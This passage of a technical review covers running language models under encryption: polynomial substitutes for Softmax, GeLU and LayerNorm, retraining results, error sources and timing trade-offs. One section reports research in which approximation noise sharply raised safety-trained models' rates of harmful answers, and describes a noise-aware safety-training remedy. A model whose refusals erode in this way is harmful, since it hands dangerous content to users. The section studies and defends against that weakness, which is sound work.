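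The penalty for a LayerNorm is the largest variance it computes in a batch, so variances of 40, 90 and 2,000 give a penalty of 2,000. Training therefore directly targets only the largest variance, which determines how wide the polynomial's interval has to be. In one model, the penalties reduced the activation functions' input range from about 70 to 20, in addition to the drop in variance from 3,300 to 300 mentioned earlier. For ReLU, the degree needed for a given error is roughly proportional to the width of the interval, so the narrower range could reduce the degree of a single polynomial by a factor of about 3.5.

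In the final stage, they replaced every remaining function with a polynomial and did no further training. The table gives the perplexity after each stage.

| Stage | 6 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.98 | 16.89 |
| New attention | 19.07 | 16.98 |
| After range training | 19.15 | 17.15 |
| All polynomials | 19.89 | 18.91 |

The new attention and the penalties did little harm. The final replacement caused 81 per cent of the total increase in the smaller model and 87 per cent in the larger one. The penalties may have done little harm because LayerNorm gives the same output when all its inputs shrink by the same factor, so a model can reduce its variances partly by scaling down its weights.

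With all its functions replaced by polynomials, the 12-layer model was barely better than the ordinary 6-layer one. Replacing them raised the average loss per token by 0.047 with 6 layers and 0.113 with 12, which suggests that errors build up from layer to layer. Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues expect more accurate polynomials to close most of the gap.

The same final step hardly affected their image classifiers. Accuracy fell from 71.0 to 70.8 per cent for one and stayed at 58.9 per cent for the other. But the comparison favours the classifiers, because they used batch normalisation and so had no inverse square root to approximate.

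### PowerSoftmax in a model with 1.4 billion parameters

In work presented at AISTATS 2026, Zimerman, Adir and colleagues applied the three-stage method to Pythia-70M and Pythia-1.4B. They used PowerSoftmax, which replaces each exponential with a power of the score. The paper describes the larger model as having 32 layers, but its timing table lists 24, the standard number for Pythia-1.4B.

PowerSoftmax attention has the same trainable parameters as ordinary attention, so training could start from Pythia's published weights. The model first trained on the Pile for 100 updates with the power set to 4. About 17,000 more updates followed, with penalties on the inputs to GeLU and PowerSoftmax. The polynomials were inserted after these updates.

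The 21 Goldschmidt steps in their division would form a polynomial with a degree in the millions if multiplied out, but the calculation has a depth of only 22. For GeLU, they used x · σ(1.702x) and approximated the sigmoid function σ. They call this formula an identity, but it differs from GeLU by up to 0.02. In Li and colleagues' tests, errors of about that size in the activation function raised Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity by 4 to 6 per cent, so a closer formula might be worth trying.

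The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Pythia-1.4B, both without examples in the prompt and with five solved examples.

| Test | Original, no examples | Polynomial, no examples | Original, five examples | Polynomial, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 61.0 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 48.7 |
| PIQA | 72.0 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 72.0 |
| WinoGrande | 56.6 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| WSC | 44.2 | 39.5 | 36.5 | 54.8 |
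| ARC-Easy | 61.7 | 60.2 | 63.3 | 61.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 27.2 | 26.5 | 27.6 | 27.7 |
| SciQ | 86.5 | 87.3 | 92.6 | 90.7 |
| LogiQA | 22.1 | 21.7 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

Without examples, the average fell from 53.9 to 52.9. With five examples, it rose from 53.7 to 54.3, but only because of WSC, a set of about 100 questions on what pronouns refer to. Without WSC, that average fell from 56.1 to 54.2.

The largest loss was on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. This makes it the closest of the eight tests to ordinary text generation, since the other seven let the model choose among listed answers. The LAMBADA score fell by 8.1 points when the prompt included five examples but by only 0.3 when it included none. This may be because the examples make the prompt longer, and a fourth power concentrates attention less sharply than an exponential when there are many tokens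 to ignore.

The polynomial version of Pythia-70M scored higher than the original on most tests, including 71.6 against 60.6 on SciQ. The polynomials are unlikely to have caused this improvement. The original's scores come from the Pythia paper, while the converted model had 17,000 extra training updates. A fair comparison would give the original the same additional training, and might also show a larger loss for Pythia-1.4B.

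Zimerman, Adir and colleagues also compared PowerSoftmax with Softmax in models trained from random weights. Perplexity on the Pile was 16.51 with PowerSoftmax and 16.05 with Softmax, a difference of 2.9 per cent. On WikiText-103, the difference was below 1 per cent for models with 6, 12 and 16 layers. These models still computed the division exactly, so the figures measure only the effect of replacing Softmax with PowerSoftmax.

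The method also worked for classification. A polynomial version of RoBERTa lost 0.7 points on MNLI, 1.2 on QNLI and 1.5 on SST-2.

Zimerman, Adir and colleagues ran only Pythia-70M under encryption, on 100 texts of 128 tokens, at 93 seconds per text. The encrypted and unencrypted versions agreed on the most likely next token 99 per cent of the time. This is the same rate of disagreement as in the example above, and here encryption noise alone caused it. The researchers acknowledge that they have not fully tested the models' ability to generate text.

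### Training without GeLU or LayerNorm

Another option is to remove some of the functions. *AERO* (Jha and Reagen, 2024) removes LayerNorm and GeLU from GPT-type models but keeps the exact Softmax, computed under MPC, so the resulting model is not a polynomial. Jha and Reagen trained each version of GPT-2 (12 layers, 125 million parameters) from random weights on 2.1 billion tokens of Python code.

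| Functions kept | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, LayerNorm and GeLU | 2.69 | – |
| Softmax, LayerNorm and ReLU | 2.76 | 2.5% |
| Softmax and ReLU | 2.94 | 9.2% |
| Softmax and GeLU | 3.20 | 18.9% |
| Softmax and LayerNorm | 3.38 | 25.6% |
| Softmax alone | training failed | – |

ReLU performed slightly worse than GeLU in models with LayerNorm but clearly better in models without it. When Jha and Reagen let the model learn the activation function's slope for negative inputs, the slope settled near zero, which is the slope ReLU uses.

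To find out why training failed with Softmax alone, they measured the entropy of each attention head:

E = −Σⱼ aⱼ ln aⱼ

where the aⱼ are the weights that one token gives to the others. Entropy is 0 when one token gets all the weight and ln n when n tokens share it equally. In the running example from the Softmax section, the weights 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032 have an entropy of 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.39.

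In the ordinary models, about 90 per cent of heads had entropies between a quarter and three-quarters of the highest value observed. With Softmax alone, 45 per cent were above that range and 33 per cent below it. Heads in the early layers spread their attention almost evenly, while those in the last layers put nearly all of it on single tokens, and the values in those last layers soon overflowed.

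Jha and Reagen stabilised training in three ways, none of which adds a nonlinear function at inference. Two of them normalise the weights of the feed-forward block instead of its outputs, and gave perplexities of 3.64 and 3.62. The third, which gave 3.48, uses two learned constants per layer:

output = βx + FFN(x)/α

Here x is the input to the feed-forward block and FFN(x) is its output. With the activation function removed, the block is two matrix products in a row. The server can merge them into one, which needs an eighth of the multiplications.

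Many heads in the early layers still spread their attention too evenly. Jha and Reagen therefore gave each head a learned target entropy and penalised the squared deviation from it when the deviation exceeded a set margin. They also let the model learn how sharp each Softmax should be. Perplexity fell to 3.21, still 19 per cent above the ordinary model's. The improvement supports their idea that overly even attention wastes a head's capacity, but they made both changes at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

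More training data did not close the gap. In a second set of tests in *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained the models on books with 512-token inputs.

| Training tokens | Ordinary GPT-2 | Softmax alone, with both fixes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 25.71 | 31.54 | 22.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 23.32 | 28.70 | 23.1% |
| 4.8 billion | 21.29 | 26.55 | 24.7% |

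The mildest change, replacing GeLU with ReLU, gave most of the speedup. On the code model, the full redesign reduced the time to generate one token from 8.2 to 4.8 minutes. The ReLU replacement alone reduced it to 6.1 minutes and raised perplexity by 2.5 per cent. This result applies to MPC, which can compute ReLU with a comparison. Under CKKS, ReLU is harder than GeLU to approximate with a polynomial because it has a corner.

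### Trained weights or random weights

Zimerman, Adir and colleagues started from a trained model, while Jha and Reagen started from random weights. In *LENS*, Liu, Ullah and Kumar (2026) compared these two starting points on Pythia-14M. Their goal was simpler AI chips, not encrypted inference, so they replaced LayerNorm and Softmax with tiny neural networks that a chip can run on its matrix hardware. These networks still contain ReLU and sigmoid functions, with a sigmoid for every pair of tokens, so they would need further changes to run efficiently under encryption.

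For LayerNorm, a network with 32 hidden units takes a token's values, x, and produces two numbers, a and b, and the layer outputs ax + b. For Softmax, one network reduces a row of scores to a single number, and another computes each score's weight from the score and that number.

Liu and colleagues trained ordinary models on about three billion tokens of educational web pages, then replaced the functions and trained the models again on the same data.

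| Model | Start | Perplexity on held-out web pages | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M, ordinary | Random weights | 56.67 | 158.71 |
| Pythia-14M, altered | Random weights | 64.70 | 184.55 |
| Pythia-14M, altered | Trained weights | 57.27 | 160.14 |
| Pythia-31M, ordinary | Random weights | 39.89 | 103.92 |
| Pythia-31M, altered | Trained weights | 40.77 | 107.29 |
| Pythia-70M, ordinary | Random weights | 30.45 | 74.14 |
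| Pythia-70M, altered | Trained weights | 31.00 | 76.33 |

Starting from trained weights rather than random ones reduced the increase in Pythia-14M's perplexity on web pages from 14 per cent to 1 per cent. Some of this advantage may come from extra training, because all three altered models that started from trained weights had seen the data twice, once before the replacement and once after, while the models that started from random weights had seen it once.

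Extra training alone can raise a model's accuracy, as it did for the image classifier DeiT-Tiny. Liu and colleagues trained the unaltered model for 50 more epochs, and its accuracy rose from the published 72.21 per cent to 74.30. The version with its functions replaced reached 73.66 per cent after 50 more epochs and distillation, above the published figure but below the retrained original.

An earlier attempt with the official Pythia-14M had failed. Liu and colleagues replaced its functions and retrained it on 624,000 samples from the Pile, roughly 0.1 per cent of its original training data. Perplexity on held-out text from the same subset was slightly better than the original model's, at 92.54 against 98.01. On WikiText, however, perplexity rose by 478.53, and accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 12 per cent to 0, so testing only on text from the subset would have missed the failure. The replacement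 had reduced the model to near-random predictions, and retraining on the small subset improved its predictions of similar text without restoring its wider knowledge of language.

### Generating whole responses

Perplexity tests give the model the correct previous tokens at every step, so they don't measure how errors build up in generated text. *MERGE* (Liang, Wang and colleagues) tested this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned to write responses in two kinds of dialogue and to compose sentences from given words.

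MERGE replaces each head's attention weights with their average over the training texts. The weights then depend only on a token's position, so the model needs no Softmax. During generation, MERGE also feeds the last layer's output straight back in as the next embedding. A model normally picks a token and looks up its embedding for the next step, but this lookup is slow under MPC because the token is secret.

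In ordinary generation, a slightly wrong output often leads to the same token and therefore to exactly the right embedding, which removes the error. MERGE instead carries the error directly into the next step. Liang and colleagues trained the model to make its outputs resemble embeddings, and added noise to the embeddings during training so that the model would tolerate errors.

The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much of a reference answer's word sequence appears in the model's answer.

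| Model | MultiWOZ (task dialogue) | CommonGen (given words) | DailyDialog (small talk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 44.2 | 27.4 | 11.4 |
| MPCFormer with 2ReLU | 48.1 | 18.6 | 13.2 |
| MPCFormer with 2Quad | training failed | training failed | training failed |
| THE-X | training failed | training failed | training failed |
| MERGE | 39.7 | 20.3 | 12.3 |
| Output fed back, no retraining | 7.1 | 1.9 | 5.7 |

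Neither 2Quad nor THE-X converged in the time allowed, although both had worked on BERT. Liang and colleagues used the training settings from each system's published code, and settings tuned for GPT-2 might have helped. Still, the result suggests that a substitution's success on classification is a poor guide to its success in text generation.

MERGE looks better on some measures than on others. On CommonGen, BERTscore, which compares meanings using BERT's internal values, fell only from 0.93 to 0.88, while NIST, which gives more credit for matching rarer word sequences, fell by 82 per cent. The nearly meaningless output in the last row of the table still had a BERTscore of 0.60.

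Replacing the nonlinear functions also saves less time in generation, because Softmax accounted for only about a third of GPT-2's running time. 2Quad made inference 1.4 times as fast as under plain CrypTen. MERGE made it 7.75 times as fast by combining simplified attention, which alone made it 1.78 times as fast, with feeding the output back, which alone made it 1.59 times as fast.

### Doing less of the work under MPC

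Marill, the system in *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference*, changes how the owner fine-tunes a model so that fewer operations need MPC. It assumes that the owner starts from a public model and has to protect only the weights that fine-tuning changes.

Marill first freezes the lower layers, whose weights stay public. Users can run those layers unencrypted on their own machines before the secure computation starts. If the owner fine-tunes only the top quarter of the layers, the MPC work falls to about a quarter. Public layers higher up would not help in the same way, because once a private weight has affected the values, MPC has to protect every later nonlinear operation.

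In the private layers, Marill uses LoRA, which keeps the public weight matrix W and adds the product of two small private matrices, A and B. For an input X, the layer computes XW + (XA)B. Multiplying by the public W needs no communication. If W is 3,200 by 3,200 and A and B have an inner dimension of 64, LoRA cuts the number of multiplications between secret values by a factor of 25.

Marill also merges several attention heads into one larger head. The number of Softmax evaluations depends on the number of heads, not their size, so merging four heads into one cuts the evaluations to a quarter without removing any parameters.

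Marill's changes made inference 3.6 to 11.3 times as fast as with standard fine-tuning, and typically kept over 90 per cent of performance on code generation, chat and translation. A loss approaching 10 per cent would be serious in many products. But Marill can leave GeLU and Softmax unchanged, and can also be combined with faster substitutes for them.

### Tokens, compute and model size

The table compares the training behind the main results. The models and tests differ, so the last column does not rank the methods.

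| Work | Largest language model | Start | Training | Hardware | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues | 95.8 million | Random | 100 passes through about 100 million words | One A100, up to 2 days | Perplexity up 12% |
| Zimerman, Adir and colleagues | 1.4 billion | Trained | About 17,100 updates | Eight A100s, up to 3 days | 1.0 point without examples |
| Jha and Reagen | About 125 million | Random | 1.2 to 4.8 billion tokens | One RTX 3090 | Perplexity up 19 to 25% |
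| Liu and colleagues | 70 million | Trained | About 3 billion tokens | One A40 | Perplexity up 2% |
| Liang and colleagues | 124 million | Trained | 50,000 updates of 4 texts | One V100, about 4.5 hours | Varies by task and measure |

If the PowerSoftmax experiments used Pythia's standard batches of about two million tokens, retraining used roughly 36 billion tokens, an eighth as many as the original training. That is probably an upper limit, because processing that many tokens in three days would have required eight A100s to run at nearly half their peak speed.

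Pythia-1.4B is the largest language model shown to recover most of its performance through training after conversion to polynomials. Researchers have used close approximations on larger models. Park and colleagues' methods keep the original weights of Llama-3-8B, which is nearly six times as large, and Fan and colleagues also use a close approximation of Softmax in the same model.

Retraining an eight-billion-parameter model on as many tokens as were used to retrain Pythia-1.4B would take about 140 days on a single A100, or two and a half weeks on eight. A company could afford that, but suitable data might be harder to find. Meta has not published the texts it used to train Llama, and an attempt to repair Pythia-14M with a narrow substitute for its training data failed.

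## Testing the converted model before it is used

A converted model can score well on a benchmark and still fail on users' encrypted text, because its polynomials may receive inputs that the calibration texts never produced and the encrypted arithmetic adds errors of its own. Without using encryption, the engineer can first look for inputs outside the fitted intervals and count invalid outputs. The next step is to compare the model's outputs with those from real encrypted runs, and then to test behaviour that an accuracy score doesn't cover, such as whether a chat model still refuses harmful requests.

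### Inputs outside the interval

The engineer runs the converted model, unencrypted, on texts unlike those used for calibration and records every input that falls outside the interval of its polynomial. The variety of the texts seems to matter more than their number. In SPA's calibration of Llama-3.2-3B, the widest interval for 1,500 Wikipedia passages was twice as wide as the widest for 39,905 HellaSwag examples.

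When the degree is high, an input only slightly outside the approximation interval can cause a large error. SPA's polynomial for GeLU on [−20, 20] has degree 62, and its last term is a constant coefficient times the Chebyshev polynomial T₆₂(x/20), which stays between −1 and 1 on the interval. If the coefficient were 0.0001, the term would be negligible inside the interval and add only 0.3 at x = 20.2, but it would add about 15,000 at x = 21, which is 5% past the endpoint. With the same coefficient, the last term of a degree-22 polynomial on [−5, 5] would add 0.05 at x = 5.25, which is also 5% past the endpoint.

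If none of 3,000 texts produces an input outside the intervals, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one text in 1,000 would do so. This holds only if users' texts resemble the test texts.

The test model also has to use exactly the functions that the server will use. *AutoPoly-HE* (Elkhatib, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) trains image classifiers with polynomial activation functions whose coefficients the model learns. Each function first clips its input to a learned range, so the polynomial never receives a value outside it. Clipping requires a comparison, which CKKS does not have. An unencrypted test that includes the clipping would therefore miss every failure caused by inputs outside that range.

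### Invalid outputs

When values grow too large for an ordinary processor, the result is infinity or "not a number", and the model gives no usable answer, as happened with NEXUS on Gemma. A good fit inside the interval does not prevent this. In tests by Li and colleagues, THOR's very accurate polynomial failed on 6 of 1,501 passages of web text with Llama. Of the three versions of SPA tested on Gemma, only the most accurate gave an invalid answer, on one of 29,536 questions.

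These failures are harder to notice under encryption, because an overflow can wrap round to a plausible but wrong number instead of producing an error. The company cannot see the number, and the hospital may receive a normal-looking label for its note. The engineer should therefore record the largest values in the unencrypted run and check that they fit within the limits of the encrypted number format.

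### Rounding and overflow in MPC

An unencrypted test in ordinary floating-point arithmetic would not show the errors that occur when products are too small or too large for the encrypted system. SHAFT keeps 16 binary digits after the point, so the smallest step between two numbers is about 0.000015. The product of 0.002 and 0.003 is less than half a step, so SHAFT cannot represent it. The square of 50,000 is 2.5 billion, which exceeds SHAFT's limit for products and wraps round to about −1.8 billion.

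A rarer error occurs when the parties shorten a product. Multiplying two numbers doubles the digits after the decimal point, so the parties have to remove the extra digits from a number neither can see. In SecureML's two-party method, each party shortens its own share. Suppose numbers wrap round at 10,000 and the parties want to drop the last two digits of 1,234.

- If the shares are 6,000 and 5,234, the hospital shortens its share to 60. The company subtracts its share from 10,000, shortens the resulting 4,766 to 47, and subtracts that from 10,000 to get 9,953. The new shares add up to 13 after wrapping round, which is within one unit of the exact 12.34.
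- If the shares are 800 and 434, the same steps give 8 and 9,905. These add up to 9,913, which stands for −87.

The method fails when the hidden number's shares add up without wrapping round. This is unlikely when the shares are random and the number is far below the wrapping limit. With 64-bit numbers and 32 bits after the binary point in each product, a product near 1 fails about once in 4.3 billion times, and the result is then wrong by about 4.3 billion. For a 512-token input, the matrix products in BERT-base have about 85 million entries, and the parties must shorten each one. If those entries were typically about 1 in size, roughly one run in 50 would contain a failure. A test of ten encrypted texts would probably miss it. Protocols that shorten products exactly avoid these failures but need more communication.

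### Noise in CKKS

In CKKS, small errors enter when the user encrypts the text and again when the server multiplies, rescales, rotates or bootstraps a ciphertext. Li and colleagues separate these errors from the others that affect an activation function:

total error ≤ target difference + polynomial error + coefficient rounding + encryption error

The target difference arises when the engineer fits a slightly different function from the one in the model, such as the erf version of GeLU for a model trained with the tanh formula. The polynomial error is the difference between the polynomial and the function it was fitted to. Coefficient rounding error arises when the polynomial's coefficients are stored with too few digits.

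For SPA's GeLU on [−20, 20], the polynomial error was 0.00043 and the encryption error was 0.0000045. Euston, a CKKS system that approximates the related function x · σ(1.702x), had a polynomial error of 0.0019 and an encryption error of 0.0026 on the same interval, so checking only the polynomial would have missed the larger source of error. Euston's calculation used 42 levels and a 35-bit scale, compared with 8 levels and a 46-bit scale for SPA's.

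Removing one bit from the scale halves the factor that multiplies each number, which roughly doubles the noise relative to the number. A smaller scale also uses less of the modulus, because each level uses about as many bits of the modulus as the scale has. Reducing the scale from 46 to 38 bits would save 64 bits over eight levels.

In the precision test mentioned earlier, scales of 46 and 42 bits kept SPA's error on [−20, 20] within a budget of 0.001, but 38 bits did not. The GeLU errors given above explain this result. Reducing the scale from 46 to 42 bits should multiply the encryption error by 16, to about 0.00007, for a total of 0.0005 with the polynomial error. Reducing it from 46 to 38 bits should multiply the encryption error by 256, to about 0.0012, for a total of 0.0016.

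Rounding the coefficients similarly used up the allowed error. With coefficients rounded to four decimal places, the polynomial errors for GeLU and x · σ(1.702x) stayed within 0.001, but the error for SiLU reached 0.00101.

These errors are the largest that Li and colleagues found at a finite set of test inputs, and the error could be larger between those inputs. The excess is at most the distance to the nearest test input times the steepest slope of the error curve. For SiLU on [−5, 5], the largest observed polynomial error was 0.000178, and the guaranteed limit calculated this way is 0.000196. They did not obtain such a guarantee for GeLU.

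### Comparing encrypted and unencrypted runs

An accurate encrypted function does not guarantee an accurate encrypted model. Sygletos, Papatsaroucha and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Based ReLU Approximation for Homomorphic Encryption-Compatible Privacy-preserving Deep Learning Models*, replaced ReLU with the quadratic 0.444x² + 0.496x + 0.082. Tested alone, the quadratic had the same mean squared error, 0.056862, with and without encryption. They then used it in a vision transformer, which classifies images, and tested the model on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

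| Replacement for ReLU | Unencrypted accuracy | Encrypted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Their quadratic | 97.3% | 68.0% |
| x² | 97.4% | 68.0% |
| Faster CryptoNets' quadratic | 97.3% | 66.0% |
| Chebyshev, degree 3 | 97.3% | 62.0% |
| Chebyshev, degree 5 | 97.6% | 64.0% |

Sygletos and colleagues attribute the larger losses of the last two polynomials partly to the extra noise from deeper calculations, but that does not explain why even x² lost 29 points. All five encrypted scores are even whole numbers, which suggests a test on as few as 50 images. If so, the difference between 68 and 62 per cent is three images and could easily be chance, though the drop from 97 per cent is too large to be. The paper also lists 1,597 seconds of encrypted training for the first model, so the encrypted and unencrypted versions may have had different weights.

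It is better to compare plaintext and encrypted runs that use the same weights and inputs. The engineer holds the decryption key during testing, so they can decrypt the values after each layer and find where the two runs diverge. A sudden divergence would suggest an overflow or an input outside the interval the polynomial was fitted to, while a gradual one would suggest accumulating noise.

The sample has to be small, because the encrypted Llama-3-8B described earlier would take about ten hours to process even 100 inputs. If all 100 answers matched the unencrypted model's, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 3 per cent. It therefore makes sense to choose inputs likely to fail, such as those that came closest to the edge of an approximation interval or those for which the model's top two answers had nearly equal scores.

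Published results also need to be checked for how much of the model ran under encryption. In *AutoPoly-HE*, the vision transformer processes the image unencrypted and produces a short summary vector, and only the final classification of that vector runs under encryption. The paper reports a time of about 0.01 seconds for a standard-sized model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with nearly all of it spent on encrypting and decrypting. An engineer can learn little from this result about how errors would build up through an encrypted transformer.

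### Whether the model still refuses harmful requests

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, but neither perplexity nor a multiple-choice score measures whether a converted model still refuses them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in ten safety-trained models in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*. They sent each model 520 harmful requests and used a fine-tuned language model to classify whether the answers were harmful. They measured usefulness by perplexity on WikiText-2.

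Researchers estimated how much error each of four private inference systems would cause in Llama-3.1-8B and added random noise of that size to the model's feed-forward blocks.

| Source of the error level | Harmful answers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No added error | 0.19% | 8.05 |
| BumbleBee | 20.56% | 11.28 |
| NEXUS | 21.15% | 12.93 |
| BOLT | 35.76% | 15.81 |
| Iron | 58.07% | 43.74 |

Errors of this size clearly weakened the model's refusals. It is much less certain that the four systems would have the same effect, because Zhang and colleagues added "theoretical equivalent noise" instead of running the systems' own protocols. Unlike random noise, a polynomial's error is always the same for a given input. The noise levels also look high. BOLT's GeLU polynomial has an average error of about 0.001, but the noise used in its place at that point in the model averaged 0.036. Iron has the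 worst result in the table, although its lookup tables are meant to be numerically precise. Llama also uses SiLU and RMSNorm instead of GeLU and LayerNorm.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models become less safe before they become less useful. The table does not support this for private inference, because even the mildest error level raised perplexity by 40 per cent. By comparison, SPA's balanced polynomials raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B by 0.02 per cent.

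Their tests on all ten models further support the claim. For each model, they searched for the noise level that produced the most harmful answers. The table gives the results for noise added at the input to the feed-forward blocks.

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.34% | 56.73% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 37.48% | 1% |
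| Mistral-7B | 34.61% | 73.18% | 4% |
| Zephyr-7B | 22.31% | 88.30% | 11% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 47.88% | 14% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.38% | 52.16% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19% | 69.23% | 84% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.15% | 82.47% | 162% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.77% | 79.50% | 212% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0% | 82.61% | 269% |

Refusals failed in the first three models while perplexity hardly changed, but in the last five, perplexity rose by at least 66 per cent. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes Llama-3.1-8B as losing almost no usefulness. But these figures are for the most harmful noise level, and refusals may have begun to fail at lower levels, before perplexity rose much.

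A test on Llama-3.1-8B shows that harmful answers can increase while perplexity barely changes. The test used TEAL, which speeds up ordinary inference by setting small internal values to zero. When TEAL zeroed 10 per cent of the values, perplexity stayed at 8.05 but harmful answers rose from 0.19 to 5 per cent. At 25 per cent, perplexity was 8.09 and harmful answers reached 28.85 per cent. An unchanged perplexity therefore does not guarantee that refusals are intact, even for a close approximation.

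Errors in the first four to seven layers, depending on the model, caused most of the damage, while errors confined to later layers had little effect. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, harmful requests normally produce similar internal values, distinct from those of harmless requests. Noise spread out the values for harmful requests until the two groups overlapped. An engineer who gives each layer its own polynomial therefore has reason to use a more accurate one in the early layers, even where a less accurate one would leave the benchmark score unchanged.

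### Safety training with simulated errors

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, QuadA (unrelated to the quadratic Quad), adds noise to the sensitive layers during safety training. It builds on direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair it minimises

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

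Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The model gives an answer with probability π, and a fixed reference model gives it with probability π₀. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The noise is present during training, so the model learns to prefer the safe answer despite it. A further term rewards similar first-layer values across requests, to keep harmful requests clustered together.

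They trained each model for one pass through 73,900 examples and compared three versions of the training.

| Noise during safety training | Harmful answers, Llama-3.1-8B | Range across ten models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.84% | 35.58–81.20% |
| 10% above the most harmful level | 45.79% | 22.06–62.35% |
| The most harmful level | 0.19% | 0–1.05% |

Safety training without noise left the models vulnerable, so the benefit did not come simply from more safety examples. Surprisingly, 10 per cent more noise made the training much less effective, even though the models trained at the right level withstood a wide range of errors. Adding noise to every layer raised perplexity without making the models safer.

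The remedy is designed for the original developer, who has the data for safety training. A company that converts someone else's model may not have that data. The training also simulates random noise rather than the errors of specific polynomials, so the company would still need to repeat the refusal test with the polynomials it intends to use.

Zhang and colleagues mention safety training after the functions have been replaced, but they did not measure whether a model distilled into polynomial form still refuses harmful requests. This can't be measured in the BERT classifiers that MPCFormer and SecFormer distilled, which do not refuse requests, or in Pythia, which its developers did not train to refuse them. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on entirely harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. Distillation on ordinary text might do the same, since it gives the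 student no examples of the teacher refusing. The owner can test for this by sending the same harmful requests to teacher and student and comparing their refusals, and can include harmless requests to check that the student hasn't started refusing those too.

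## Weighing the time saved against the accuracy lost

A converted model that passes these tests is worth using only if the time it saves justifies the accuracy it loses. Total running times can mislead, because two systems usually differ in several functions at once. Changing one function at a time gives a clearer comparison of the seconds saved and the points of accuracy lost.

### One replacement at a time

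Li and colleagues timed MPCFormer's replacements separately on BERT-base. The table gives the speedups for 512-token film reviews and for three GLUE tasks (QNLI, CoLA and RTE) at 128 tokens. Each time is the unaltered model's 59.0 seconds divided by the speedup. The last column gives the fall in the average GLUE score after distillation.

| Functions | Speedup, 512 tokens | Time, 512 tokens | Speedup, 128 tokens | Points lost on GLUE |
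|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quad and Softmax | 1.24 | 47.6 s | 1.13 | 0.5 |
| GeLU and 2ReLU | 1.76 | 33.5 s | 1.40 | 1.1 |
| GeLU and 2Quad | 2.65 | 22.3 s | 1.55 | 2.1 |
| Quad and 2ReLU | 2.61 | 22.6 s | 1.93 | 3.3 |
| Quad and 2Quad | 5.26 | 11.2 s | 2.20 | 4.7 |

Speedup ratios are a poor guide to what each replacement contributes, because they depend on how long the model took beforehand. Quad saves about 11 seconds whether or not the model already has 2Quad, but that makes the original model only 1.24 times as fast, while it doubles the speed of the model with 2Quad.

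The second replacement saves less time for each point of accuracy lost, because the two replacements together lose more accuracy than the sum of their separate losses. On the GLUE tasks, Quad saves about 23 per cent of the running time per point lost when used alone, but only about 7 per cent in a model that already has 2Quad.

On the film reviews, no distilled version lost more than 0.2 points, so using both replacements is an easy choice there. For long texts, Quad with 2ReLU is hard to justify. In the table it takes as long as GeLU with 2Quad, and judging by the GLUE scores it is less accurate.

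### Why longer inputs gain more

Going from 128 to 512 tokens multiplies the number of GeLU evaluations by 4 but the number of exponentials in Softmax by 16, because attention compares every pair of tokens. Softmax then takes up a larger share of the running time, so replacing it saves more. Using 2Quad alone cuts the running time by 35 per cent at 128 tokens and by 62 per cent at 512.

Quad's share of the saving also rises with length, from 12 to 19 per cent, which the growth of Softmax cannot explain. This is probably because some steps, such as starting each operation and waiting for each message, take about the same time whatever the length, so they make up a larger share of the running time for short texts.

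### What an accurate GeLU costs

*SecFormer* compares complete systems for BERT-base on three servers with V100 graphics cards and a fast connection. All the systems ran on CrypTen, including a new implementation of PUMA. The times are in seconds.

| System | GeLU | Softmax | LayerNorm | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | 16.3 | 42.2 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 69.7 |
| MPCFormer | 0.35 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
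| SecFormer | 8.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 |

SecFormer's total time is only 5 per cent above MPCFormer's because its faster LayerNorm and faster division inside 2Quad together save 6.8 seconds, which offsets most of the time that its accurate GeLU adds. An owner who wanted Quad could use those improvements too. Replacing SecFormer's GeLU with Quad would cut the total by about 40 per cent, from 19.5 to about 11.7 seconds.

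For BERT-large, the same substitution would cut SecFormer's time by 36 per cent, from 39.1 to about 25 seconds. This estimate is slightly less certain because the paper lists the same time for Quad in both models, even though BERT-large has twice as many layers.

By the same method, SecFormer would take about 60 seconds with PUMA's Softmax instead of 2Quad. 2Quad therefore saves 41 seconds, and it lowers the average score on five GLUE tasks by 0.9 points. Adding Quad saves another 8 seconds but lowers the average by another 3.4 points. In BERT-large, Quad saves 14 seconds and loses almost 25 points. Replacing Softmax thus saves much more time per point lost than replacing GeLU, even though GeLU adds eight times as much time as the totals imply.

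These times may be too low for a secure system. Kei and Chow point out that SecFormer's results rely on CrypTen's three-party method for truncating products, which other researchers have found to be insecure.

### Faster protocols for accurate functions

A crude substitution saves the difference between its own running time and that of the accurate function. A faster protocol for the accurate function reduces this saving, but the lost accuracy and the work of retraining stay the same. In *SecFormer*'s tests, CrypTen's GeLU takes 16.5 seconds, and replacing it with Quad saves 16.1 seconds. Replacing SecFormer's faster GeLU with Quad saves only 7.8 seconds.

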